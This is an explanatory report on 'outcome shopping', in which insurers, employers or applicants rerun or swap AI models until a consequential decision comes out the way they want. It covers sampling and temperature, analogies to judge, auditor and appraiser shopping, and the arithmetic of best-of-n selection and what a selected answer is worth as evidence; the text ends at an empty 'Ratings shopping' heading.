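# Preventing outcome shopping by resampling or swapping AI models in consequential decisions

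## How an AI system produces a decision, and what its users can change

Outcome shopping means obtaining several AI outputs for one case, choosing one for the outcome it gives, and presenting it as the ordinary result. It matters most in consequential decisions, which are those that materially affect someone's money, work, health, liberty or legal rights. Examples include whether a bank lends, an employer interviews an applicant or an insurer pays. Outcome shopping is possible only when the outputs differ and someone is free to choose among them. Both conditions hold for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, partly because of how the models produce text and partly because of how companies sell them.

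### Scoring models and language models

Automated decisions are older than language models. A lender's credit model takes a fixed set of facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and missed payments, and computes one number from them. Huyen (2024) gives the example of a spam filter, which computes a probability for each of two classes, such as 90% spam and 10% not spam. The same filter produces the same probabilities every time it processes the same email. The institution using a model applies a cut-off to its output, and anyone who wants a different result has to change the facts, the cut-off or the model.

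A language model also computes probabilities, but for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Google Cloud's developer page *Content generation parameters* gives a rule of thumb of four characters per token, or 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns those scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling. An answer of several hundred words takes hundreds of draws, and the same question can produce different text the next time.

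Temperature is a setting that makes the draw more or less even. As Castillo (2025), in *Controlling randomness in LLMs*, explains, the software scales the scores by the temperature before it turns them into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose that the model has only two possible tokens and that at a temperature of 1 it gives "pay" a probability of 70% and "deny" 30%. The odds are 7 to 3, and the formula raises those odds to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds become 49 to 9, and the probability of "deny" falls to about 16%. At a temperature of 2 it rises to about 40%. At 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which here is "pay", although Google Cloud warns that slight variation is still possible, because of how the servers carry out the arithmetic.

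A related setting, top-P, excludes the least likely tokens. In Google Cloud's example, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With top-P at 0.5, the software draws only between A and B, whose probabilities add up to 0.5. In the two-token case, a top-P of 0.6 would remove "deny" because the probability of "pay" alone exceeds 0.6.

The system draws each token using a random number generator, a procedure whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting number called the seed. For example, the generator might produce a number between 0 and 1, with "pay" chosen for anything below 0.7 and "deny" for anything above. The same seed gives the same number and so, other things being equal, the same token. Google Cloud uses a random seed for each request by default. If the customer fixes the seed, the company promises only a "best effort" to return the same response.

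The two-token case leaves out most of what happens in a current model. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to OpenAI, this hidden text can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which the customer pays for but cannot read. An early draw can greatly affect the result. If the model's third sentence describes some damage as gradual, later sentences will tend to build on that description, and the verdict may reflect it. The chance of a given verdict therefore depends on the whole chain of steps, and no simple formula relates it to the temperature.

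### The insurer and the burst pipe

For example, a home insurer might receive a claim for a pipe that leaked in a policyholder's kitchen. The policy covers sudden leaks but not slow ones, and the plumber's report is ambiguous. A claims employee gives a language model the policy, the report and the photographs, and asks whether to pay. Over many runs on the same file, the model answers "pay" 70% of the time and "deny" 30% of the time.

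The 30% is a made-up figure, but the setting is realistic enough. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) describes how insurers can use AI to sort claims, sending simple ones to fast settlement, complex ones to human adjusters and possibly fraudulent ones to investigators. Small or straightforward claims may be paid without any human involvement. *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*, a trade-press article from PYMNTS, cites survey figures showing that 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 92% of health insurers use AI, plan to use it or plan to explore it. These figures include companies that have not started using AI, and uses that have nothing to do with deciding claims.

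The insurer in this example is the chooser, because it decides how many times to run the case and on which model. The policyholder is the subject, the person the decision is about. The reviewer is whoever examines the decision later, such as a court, an insurance regulator, an auditor or an appeal body. The chooser can see every run. The subject gets a letter with one result, and the reviewer starts with whatever file the insurer kept.

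In practice, the chooser is often one person inside the company, whose interests may differ from the company's. An adjuster with a savings target might rerun the file after a "pay" result, while one who feels sorry for the policyholder might rerun it after a "deny".

Nobody in the example can see the 30% from a single answer. The spam filter shows its 90% and 10% every time, so users can tell when an email is borderline. But a single run of the language model produces "deny" with reasons that may be just as convincing as the reasons for "pay" in the next run. The insurer has to run the model repeatedly to learn that the case is close, which the subject usually cannot do.

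OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of its APIs (the interfaces through which customers' software sends requests to a model), describes a partial exception. Customers can request the probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens at each position in the answer, though support for such settings differs by model. For a one-word verdict without prior reasoning, these probabilities would show the 70% and 30% split. After several thousand tokens of reasoning, they show only how likely the verdict was given that particular reasoning, which might be 99% "deny" in one run and 99% "pay" in the next.

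### What the chooser can change

The chooser can run the case again without changing anything. This takes almost no effort, since one request to OpenAI's API can return up to 128 answers to the same input.

The employee can also change the prompt. They can ask "Is this claim covered?" or "Does any exclusion apply to this claim?", put the plumber's report first or last, and tell the model to read the policy strictly or generously. People often reword questions for good reasons, so rewording looks less suspicious than running the same prompt a tenth time.

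Customers have lost some of their control over a model's settings. OpenAI's API accepts temperatures from 0 to 2 on models that support the setting. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* to leave out temperature, top-P and the similar setting top-K. For the previous version, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says in *Claude Fable 5.1* that the temperature must be 1.0 or unset. An insurer that uses that model cannot turn down the randomness to get steadier answers.

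Customers can still set the effort level, which guides how much reasoning the model does. OpenAI offers up to seven levels, from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and Anthropic offers five for Claude Fable 5.2. Changing the level changes the chain of reasoning and possibly the verdict. The level can also change without anyone choosing it. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort by default and Claude Fable 5.2 at high, so a company that switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 without ever setting the level gets more effort than before. Requests still succeed, and the only signs of the change are different costs, speed and results.

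A developer can change the model version by editing the model's name in one line of code. OpenAI lists about 90 names, some of them dated snapshots of the same model. Several have an announced shutdown date, so customers sometimes have to change versions. An insurer's mid-year version change is therefore not suspicious in itself, but it would matter if the insurer ran the burst-pipe file on both versions and kept the answer it liked.

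Changing vendors often takes much less work than it used to, when it meant a new contract and new software. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Fable 5.2 both directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a company that already rents computing from one of them can get the model from its existing supplier.

Rerunning the model or switching to another one costs little. If the claim file runs to 15,000 words, or about 20,000 tokens, and the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, the first run on Claude Fable 5.2 costs 36 cents at Anthropic's prices ($8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens). Reruns can cost less, because Anthropic charges 20 cents per million tokens for input it still holds in temporary storage. If it holds the whole file, the input costs less than half a cent and a rerun costs about 20 cents. Ten runs would then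 cost about $2.20. Claude Opus 5.5 charges half as much per token, so the first run costs 18 cents. A second human adjuster would need to read the file again, at an adjuster's wages, and might remember the first adjuster's view or talk to them about it.

### How readily people switch

Surveys from 2026 suggest that many people are already used to moving between AI services. None of them measured outcome shopping in official decisions, and asking two chatbots about a recipe is very different from an insurer discarding an AI system's decision to pay a claim.

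Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 users of AI chat services in late 2025. The 170 active users with complete data on platform use had used an average of 2.83 platforms in the past six months, with a median of 3. Of these users, 82.4% had used at least two platforms and 52.9% at least three. Awan and colleagues say switching takes negligible effort because a user can open another browser tab. They inferred this from the pattern of use and did not measure it, but it is hard to dispute for consumer chatbots.

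Awan and colleagues surveyed an atypical group. They recruited mainly through Reddit communities about AI and productivity and through professional networks, and nearly 80% of the respondents used AI chat daily. The survey also left out companies that use models through an API, as an insurer probably would.

A representative sample gives a somewhat lower figure but supports the same conclusion. *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) describes a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, in which 44% said they ever use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. Those shares add up to 116% of adults, but only about half of adults use any chatbot (*About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, Pew Research Center, 2026), so the average chatbot user has used roughly 2.3 of the seven. This average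 could hide a large group who use only ChatGPT and a smaller group who use nearly all of them.

The best evidence on why people use several AI services comes from a small study. In *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten people in their twenties keep a diary of their AI use for four days, which produced 129 entries, and then interviewed them. All ten had a main model and turned to others as needed, partly because Pyo and colleagues recruited only people who regularly used at least two. Four of them took one model's answers to another to look for errors, which is close to the opposite of outcome shopping. One pasted Claude's answer into ChatGPT and asked for its view, hoping to provoke a debate and then a compromise.

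Four participants said they sometimes stayed with a familiar model because explaining their background to a new one was more trouble than it was worth. Switching would take much less effort for the insurer than for a person with months of chat history, because the insurer's claim file contains the background and goes to any model in the same form.

A user who stays with one model can still reject its first answer. One participant, a graduate student in computer science, said that he does not switch models when a result disappoints him. He assumes that he gave too little information, so he supplies more test cases and will "grill the model until it passes the criteria". This is fine when the criteria are test cases, because whether an answer passes does not depend on who is asking. The insurer has no such test for whether a leak was sudden. An employee who kept pressing the model about the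 burst-pipe file would need another way to decide when to stop, and the easiest is to stop at the answer the employee wanted.

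## What outcome shopping is, and how it differs from a second opinion

Throwing away an AI system's answer is often reasonable. The graduate student who kept pressing a model until its answer passed his test cases was being careful, and so is an adjuster who reruns a file after noticing a missing photograph. A definition of outcome shopping has to leave these people alone and still catch the employee who reruns the burst-pipe file until it comes out as "deny". Four conditions do this:

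- Several outputs are available for the same case.
- The chooser sees them before settling on one.
- The choice depends on which way they come out.
- The chooser presents the chosen output as the ordinary result.

All four conditions have to hold. Suppose the employee runs the burst-pipe file three times, gets "pay", "pay" and "deny", and writes to the policyholder that the insurer reviewed the claim with AI and concluded that the leak was gradual. Every word of that may be true, but the policyholder will assume that the insurer put the file through its usual process and got this answer, when two of the three runs returned "pay". The "ordinary result" is whatever the subject or a reviewer would reasonably assume it to be, so a chooser can meet the last condition just by not mentioning the other runs.

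An employee who reruns a file after a "pay" is choosing by outcome if they would not have rerun it after a "deny". Good intentions make no difference. An adjuster who reruns a file after a "deny" out of sympathy for the policyholder is also choosing by outcome. So is one who sincerely finds the reasoning in a later "deny" run more convincing, but would not have looked for better reasoning if the first run had been a "deny". A reviewer can rarely tell from one file whether the outcome drove the rerun, but a record of reruns over several hundred files would show whether most of them followed a "pay".

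### Six hard cases

Suppose the employee consults three models, reports all three answers to the policyholder, and denies the claim even though two of the answers supported paying it. This is not outcome shopping, because the insurer has not passed off one answer as the ordinary result. The policyholder may have a strong complaint about the decision, and can use the reported answers to support it.

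Reruns to fix typing errors are harder to classify. An employee might enter the wrong year for the leak, notice the error, correct it and run the file again. This normally isn't outcome shopping, because the employee would have corrected the year whatever the model had answered. It is outcome shopping if the employee looks for typing errors only after the model answers "pay". Each correction is then genuine, but mistakes that favour the insurer stay in the files, so whether an output is kept depends on the outcome.

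An employee who plans to stop at the first "deny" is outcome shopping once they have discarded a "pay", even if they claim to have simply used the latest run, because the outcome decides when they stop. If the first run gives "deny", the employee discards nothing and the policyholder gets the same result as from a single honest run. The employee's plan is just as bad, but no outcome shopping has occurred on that file.

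An insurer is also outcome shopping if the vendor releases a new version of the model and the insurer reruns only the claims that the old version would have paid. The new version may well be better, and the insurer may have good reasons to upgrade, but it has let the old outcome decide which claims get the new version. Rerunning every open claim would not count as outcome shopping, and neither would using the new version only for new claims. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ask whether a firm may use an entirely new model to judge a dispute about an old output. They recommend that firms keep dated versions of their models, so that they can settle such a dispute using the one in use at the time.

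An insurer that tests two vendors on last year's closed claims and signs with the one that denies more isn't outcome shopping, because it commits to the vendor before it sees an output for any future claim. Many people would find this worse than a single rerun, since it affects thousands of policyholders, but the objection should be to the harsh rule the insurer has adopted and applies to everyone. The insurer would be outcome shopping if it ran each pending claim through both vendors and denied the claim if either answer was "deny".

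Policyholders can also shop for outcomes. One might ask a chatbot ten times whether the policy covers a leak, then attach the only favourable answer to a letter of complaint. The answer is harmless as an argument, since adjusters expect claimants to send their best arguments. It becomes outcome shopping if the policyholder implies that the model normally gives this answer. People can do the same with an institution's own tool. If a lender's website gives instant decisions and accepts repeat applications, an applicant can reapply until approved, and an approval on the fifth attempt looks like the lender's ordinary result.

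### Second opinions

People often seek a second opinion because they dislike the first. Patients are more likely to consult another doctor when the first recommends surgery than when the first recommends rest. A rule against every rerun that follows an unwelcome answer would therefore forbid many honest second opinions.

The patient, however, hears both opinions and bears the consequences of choosing between them. The insurer chooses for a policyholder who hears only one. Getting a second opinion is honest if the chooser reports both answers, or picks one for reasons that would still hold if the verdicts were swapped. Taking the majority of five runs on every file meets the second condition, and an open appeal meets the first because both decisions stay on the record.

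Accountants have made a similar distinction based on motive. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, quotes Espahbodi and Hendrickson, who call it opinion shopping when managers look for an accountant who will agree to a result they already want. The distinction is sensible, but motives are hard to check. A reviewer can much more easily check what the chooser kept and what they reported.

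### Choosing a model instead of a result

Researchers have named several related practices, most of which involve selecting a model or an analysis. In p-hacking, a researcher tries different analyses of the same data until one gives a statistically significant result. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) describes an equivalent for discrimination tests, in which a company tries many models until one looks non-discriminatory on the test data, though it may still discriminate in use. A company can do this by accident.

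Black and colleagues trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, aiming to reduce the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable decisions. They repeated this on ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, about 20 percentage points, compared with 9 to 11 for the others. But on one split its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. By reporting only that split, a company could make the model with the largest average gap look like the fairest.

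D-hacking isn't outcome shopping, because it misleads a regulator about a model that then applies the same rule to every applicant, and nobody picks the answer for a particular person. Trying many models isn't wrong in itself. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) points out that equally accurate models are common, so a company that makes some effort can almost certainly find one that discriminates less than its current model. Sceptics worry that this search could go on forever, and *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a procedure for showing that a company has searched enough. Black and colleagues want companies to document every analysis and register their fairness tests in advance.

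Sometimes a person chooses a model for the result it gives one individual. Chou and colleagues call this soft manipulation. It relies on predictive multiplicity, which means that models of about equal accuracy can disagree about the same individual. The researchers trained between 2,398 and 2,782 models on each of four standard datasets and compared them with a reference model, the one an analyst with no stake in the result would have picked. They counted the people for whom at least one model reversed the reference model's decision with a prediction error no more than 1% worse.

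| Dataset | People whose decision a chooser could reverse |
|---|---|
| US applicants for home-equity credit | 12.8% |
| Florida defendants, predicting rearrest | 38.4% |
| US census records, predicting income | 4.6% |
| German credit applicants | 48.5% |

The German figure comes from only 200 people, and all four figures apply to a chooser willing to train thousands of models. When Chou and colleagues also required the models to pass other tests of accuracy and fairness, the shares fell to between 3.4% and 35%.

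Soft manipulation meets all four conditions, so it is a form of outcome shopping, even though the chooser can describe it as model selection. An auditor who receives the chosen model's data and code can rebuild it and get the same answer, because the model is genuine. To detect the shopping, the auditor would need to know about the other 2,000 or so models. Chou and colleagues also describe hard manipulation, in which someone edits a model's internal numbers to change one person's result. This is tampering, which an auditor with the code can find. Someone using a language model needs neither method, because running the same model again may be enough to change the result.

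### Choosing a judge

Litigants, companies and lenders chose their evaluators long before AI, and several kinds of rules developed in response. The ways of choosing differ in how much the chooser knows about the answer before committing to an evaluator. A litigant who picks a judge knows the least, because they can rely only on the judge's record and reputation.

American lawyers accept forum shopping, which means choosing among the courts that could hear a case. Choosing the individual judge is more controversial, according to *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026). Most of the 94 federal district courts assign cases at random, according to U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024), but some do so only within the division where the plaintiff files. Some divisions have only one judge, so a plaintiff can choose that judge by filing there. Strictly,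 this isn't outcome shopping, because the plaintiff commits before seeing a ruling. It resembles the insurer's choice of a harsh vendor, except that the plaintiff chooses for one case at a time.

The best evidence on random assignment comes from Waco, Texas. Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, became the only district judge there in 2018 and encouraged patent owners to file in Waco. Waco's federal court had been receiving about one patent case a month. By 2021 it was receiving a quarter of all patent cases in the United States. In July 2022 the chief judge of the federal district that includes Waco ordered that Waco's patent cases be assigned randomly among the district's twelve judges.

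*Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, 2024) compared filings in the district with those in other districts before and after the order. Albright's share of new patent cases fell from 100% to an average of 11%, as the order almost guaranteed. But new filings also fell by 71%, from 76 a month to 22, so most plaintiffs had apparently filed there to get Albright as their judge.

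These figures exclude cases related to ones already pending, which the order let Albright keep. Bloomberg Law's *West Texas Still Tops Patent Venues, Even After Cases Randomized* included them and counted 127 of 308 cases going to Albright after the order. Bloomberg Law's *The West Texas Exodus in Patent Law Didn’t Materialize* reported that filings in the whole district fell only from 82 a month to 64. Helmers and Love also had funding from a computer industry association. Still, the two sets of numbers are compatible, because random assignment worked on the cases it covered, while the exception for related cases, which sensibly exists for efficiency, let much of the old pattern continue.

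A national policy has worked less well. In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, called for suits that seek to block or compel government action to be assigned to judges at random across the whole district. The Federal Bar Association's *Forum Shoppers Beware* gives an example in which this cuts the chance of drawing a division's only judge from near certainty to 6.25%. But the ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'* reported that the committee behind the policy soon described it as guidance that left courts their discretion. Daniel and Alex Klerman studied challenges to immigration policies and found, on limited evidence, that the Conference's policy had not curbed judge shopping. Their abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026), recommends nationwide random assignment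 for litigation of national importance.

One likely reason for the difference is that Waco's plaintiffs were subject to an order, while district courts could ignore the national policy. An insurer could likewise ignore its own voluntary rule on reruns. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* gives a pessimistic assessment of piecemeal curbs and suggests giving both sides some choice. In the burst-pipe case, that might mean letting the policyholder pick a model as well.

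### Changing auditors

A company that changes auditors usually knows more about the likely outcome than a litigant does, because its managers deal with the auditor all year and can often tell when an unfavourable opinion is coming. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* defines opinion shopping as looking for another auditor who will give a clean opinion when the current one probably won't. It studies clients who change partners within one audit firm, much as an insurer might change versions of one vendor's model. According to the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019), staying with an auditor who is already easy to influence can also be opinion shopping.

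The main American remedy is disclosure. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* explains that a company listed in the United States has to report a change of auditor within four business days. It also has to report disagreements with the old auditor and any modified opinions from the previous two years. Disclosure is meant to alert investors and make managers hesitate to switch auditors.

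Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals by US companies between 1996 and 1998. Earlier American studies had compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first, found no general improvement, and concluded that shopping was futile. But a declining company might get a bad opinion from its new auditor even though its old auditor would have been more likely to give it one. Lennox therefore used data on companies that kept their auditors as well as those that changed, and predicted what opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice.

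The 17% depends on those predictions because nobody can observe the opinion a dismissed auditor would have given. Outcome shopping with AI is easier to measure because the discarded outputs existed, and a reviewer with a complete record could count them.

Researchers disagree about how much harm opinion shopping does. The finance publication CFO reported on 142 companies that went bankrupt. Auditors had given clean opinions to 45% of those that shopped for one, but to only 19% of the rest. But *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality* examined US companies that got better opinions by moving to another office of the same audit firm. These companies tended to choose offices that raised fewer false alarms, and they reported higher-quality earnings than companies that did not shop, so some of them were probably leaving an auditor who was wrong.

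The disclosures companies make when they fire an auditor have been little use to investors. In *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*, Roddel (2021) describes research by Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Sustersic Stevens on about 1,400 firings. The disagreements that companies disclosed did not predict whether they would later have to correct their accounts, but the date of the firing did. Companies that fired an auditor in the second half of the financial year, or during the audit work after it, were roughly 40% more likely to have to make a correction. Lennox had also found that dismissals motivated by opinion shopping came later in the reporting period than others. If the same holds for AI, a reviewer would learn more from the number and timing of an insurer's reruns than from its explanations for them.

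Companies also have an internal check: an audit committee of directors oversees the choice of auditor. Lennox found that these committees were more likely to disapprove of dismissals motivated by opinion shopping. When a committee disapproved, its independent members were more likely to leave, because they resigned in protest or managers removed them. A compliance officer who objects to an insurer's reruns could also resign or be removed.

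### Pressing appraisers

Property appraisal comes closest to rerunning an AI model, because the lender can see the appraiser's figure and then order another. The pressure is mostly against low appraisals. If the appraisal is below the agreed price, the buyer may need a larger deposit or lose the loan, and the sale may fall through. An appraisal slightly above the price causes no immediate problem. *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct* (Ding and Nakamura, 2015) reports that only 5% of appraisals were below the purchase price in a 1993 file of loans acquired by Fannie Mae, a large government-sponsored buyer of mortgages. The file contained only loans that went through, so the share for all applications was probably higher.

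In 2007 New York's attorney general sued over appraisals for the bank Washington Mutual, which had pressed an appraisal company for high values and got it to draw up a list of acceptable appraisers. The case led to the Home Valuation Code of Conduct, which took effect in May 2009 for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The code required lenders to keep their loan staff independent of the appraisal function and limit the staff's contact with appraisers. An insurer could similarly take control of model reruns away from adjusters who have savings targets.

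Ding and Nakamura compared loans under the code with loans outside it. The share of appraisals below the agreed price rose by at least 2.1 percentage points, and the share at least 5% above it fell. Appraisals were still too high on average. The share of applications turned down for insufficient collateral also rose by 1.2 percentage points; among loans outside the code, it was 5.6%. This happened during a housing crash, and Ding and Nakamura think these changes may have made the fall in prices worse.

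Some of the missing high valuations had probably hidden real risk. *Appraisal inflation* (Shi and Zhang, 2015) found that refinanced loans under the code defaulted less often than those outside it, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Fannie Mae's current *Appraiser Independence Requirements* also let a lender order a second appraisal only on listed grounds. One is that the first appraisal shows signs of a fault, which the lender must note in the file. Another is that the lender is following a written review process, set up beforehand, with a policy of selecting the most reliable appraisal, not the highest. Federal lending rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) similarly let lenders ask for corrections and obtain several valuations to select the most reliable one.

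For the burst-pipe file, these rules would allow a rerun if the employee had noticed and recorded a missing page, but not if the only reason was that the answer was "pay". The rules could still be abused. A loan officer who wants the higher figure can usually find some reason to call it more reliable, just as an employee can prefer the reasoning in the "deny" run. This is harder to do if the written process also specifies, before anyone sees a figure, what makes one appraisal more reliable than another.

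## The arithmetic of best-of-n selection

An employee who wants to deny the burst-pipe claim will usually need only a few runs. Each run has a 70% chance of "pay", so the chance that two runs both give "pay" is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. That leaves a 51% chance of at least one "deny". In general, if each run has a chance p of giving the wanted answer and the runs are independent, the chance of getting it at least once in n runs is

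1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a single run has a 30% chance of giving the desired outcome (p = 0.3), the chance of getting it at least once is 66% after three independent runs, 83% after five and 97% after ten. Reruns of an unchanged prompt are nearly independent because the software normally draws new random numbers each time.

Best-of-n selection means making n runs and keeping the one that ranks highest by some criterion, which here is the outcome. The employee can stop at the first "deny" without lowering the chance of getting one within n runs. With no limit on runs, the employee will need 1/p on average, or 3.3. With Claude Fable 5.2, the first run costs 36 cents and each rerun about 20 cents, so the average cost is about 83 cents.

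### Which claims change

The effect across all of an insurer's claims depends on how many are close calls. Suppose the policy clearly covers 70 of 100 claims, and the model denies each of these in 1% of runs. Another 20 are as unclear as the burst pipe claim. The policy clearly excludes the last 10, and the model denies each of these in 95% of runs.

| Claims | Expected denials, one run each | Best of five | Best of ten |
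|---|---|---|---|
| 70 clearly covered | 0.7 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 20 unclear | 6.0 | 16.6 | 19.4 |
| 10 clearly excluded | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| All 100 | 16.2 | 30.1 | 36.1 |

Taking the best of five runs nearly doubles denials, from about 16 to 30. About 11 of the 14 extra denials fall on the unclear claims, where a denial would surprise a reviewer least. The clearly excluded claims add almost nothing because a single run already denies nearly all of them. Five runs most affect a claim with about a 33% chance of denial in a single run, raising that chance by 53 percentage points.

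A reviewer who knew only the insurer's average denial rate of 16.2% would overestimate the number of denials from best of five. The formula would predict 59, about twice the true figure, because using the average treats every claim as moderately uncertain when most are not.

Even a clear claim is at risk if the insurer can keep rerunning the model until it gets a denial. If each run has a 1% chance of denial, the chance of at least one denial is about 10% after ten runs and about 40% after fifty. Fifty runs would cost around $10, far less than repairing a kitchen.

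### Numerical scores

Many systems produce a score instead of a verdict. Suppose an employer asks a model to rate an applicant's interview answers out of 100. Over many runs on the same answers, the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. The expected value of the highest of n scores, measured in standard deviations above the average, is

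n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a run falls below x. For the highest score to be x, one run has to land there and the other n − 1 have to fall below it. The result is about 1.16 for five runs, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty, so the applicant's best score would average 65.8, 67.7 or 69.3.

The gain from each extra run shrinks quickly, but a few points can matter a lot near a cut-off. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 65, a single run gives this applicant a 16% chance of an interview. Taking the best of five runs raises that to 58%, and the best of ten raises it to 82%. A selected score of 65.8 wouldn't look odd either, since about one in eight single runs scores at least that high.

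*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To see what selection alone could do, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Chance could easily explain the 17-point gap, since each score had a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 points, yet four other models ranked between the two copies.

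They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, so a company that picks the best of several versions may get a better model as well as a luckier score. When an employer reruns one model on the same applicant, any improvement in the result is due only to chance.

### What a selected answer is worth as evidence

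A favourable answer is weaker evidence if someone reran the model or swapped models to get it. Suppose the model answers "deny" in 80% of runs when the leak was slow and denial is right, and in 20% of runs when the leak was sudden and denial is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. A reviewer multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio, so if they started at even odds, a "deny" from the only run takes them to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that denial is right.

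Now suppose that the insurer makes n runs and presents a "deny" if it gets one. The reviewer learns only that at least one run said "deny", and the likelihood ratio becomes

(1 − 0.2ⁿ) / (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

| Runs | Chance of a "deny" if denial is right | Chance if denial is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance that denial is right, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 4.00 | 80% |
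| 2 | 96% | 36% | 2.67 | 73% |
| 5 | over 99% | 67% | 1.49 | 60% |
| 10 | over 99% | 89% | 1.12 | 53% |

The insurer would almost certainly get at least one "deny" in ten runs no matter what had happened to the pipe, so the "deny" it shows is very little evidence about the pipe.

The discarded outputs can reverse the conclusion. Each "deny" multiplies the odds in favour of denial by 4, and each "pay" divides them by 4. If the insurer got four "pay" answers and then a "deny", the five answers together have a likelihood ratio of 1/64, which favours payment by 64 to 1. The policyholder's letter reports only the "deny", which appears to favour denial by 4 to 1. A reviewer who knows that the insurer stops at the first "deny" can work this out from just the total number of runs, including the discarded ones.

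These figures hold only if the model's mistakes vary from run to run. A model might instead misread a particular plumber's report the same way every time. If all its mistakes repeated like this, rerunning it would change nothing and the ratio would stay at 4. Real models probably make both kinds of mistake, so selection would weaken the evidence by less than the table shows.

A reviewer who doesn't know n cannot make the right correction, and the chosen output doesn't reveal n, because a "deny" from the fifth run looks just like one from the first. Even a reviewer who knew that half of all insurers made one run and half took the best of ten would have to use a ratio of about 1.65 for every "deny". That is far too low for an honest insurer that made one run, where the correct ratio is 4, and too high for one that took the best of ten, where it is 1.12.

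If the reviewer reran the same model on the burst-pipe file, they would find that "deny" comes up 30% of the time. This wouldn't prove that the insurer had selected its result, since 30% of honest insurers would have got a "deny" on their only run. Selection is much easier to detect across many files. If the reviewer found 17 denials among the 20 unclear claims, where single runs should give about six, the chance of getting at least that many without selection would be less than one in a million. But the reviewer would need the same model and settings to establish the 30%.

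An auditor's work grows with the number of options a company has, even if the company declares them all beforehand. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, study vendors whose systems may decline to answer some inputs. A vendor claims that at least one rule from a fixed menu would let its system answer, say, 90% of inputs with at most 10% errors. To refute this, the auditor has to show that every rule on the menu fails. For small margins and large menus, the number of test cases required is roughly proportional to

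K(1 − κ) / (κγ²)

where K is the number of separate score ranges that a rule may combine, κ is the share of inputs the system must answer, and γ is the margin by which the claim fails. Doubling K roughly doubles the work. On a small sample some bad rule will look good by luck, just as one of several runs will score high by luck. A longer menu doesn't make the auditor more likely to reject a true claim, but it does make a false one harder to catch.

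Their menu contains rules for a whole system, so the formula doesn't apply directly to reruns of one claim. But an insurer's reviewer has a similar problem with all the models, prompts and effort levels the insurer could have used, and it is harder because nobody has declared that menu.

### Switching models

If a second model also has a 30% chance of "deny" on the burst-pipe file, running the file on it once helps the chooser exactly as much as rerunning the first model once. Switching helps more if the second model's chance is higher, and it is the only option when each model gives the same answer every time, as a credit-scoring model does.

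Suppose five vendors sell models of this fixed kind and each model denies 30% of unclear claims. If their verdicts were independent, 83% of these claims would get at least one denial, as with five runs of a language model. But models often learn from similar data and may make the same mistakes. If all five models shared one verdict on half of the claims and answered independently on the other half, the share with at least one denial would fall to 57%, about what 2.3 independent draws would give. Each extra vendor soon adds little, and even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than three independent draws.

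Correlation between models' scores similarly reduces the expected gain from taking the highest. If every pair of models has a correlation of 0.5 in its scores, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71. Best of five then adds 0.82 standard deviations instead of 1.16, so it gains slightly less than best of three with independent draws. The correlation between real models has to be measured, and it may differ between loans and insurance claims.

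### Ratings shopping

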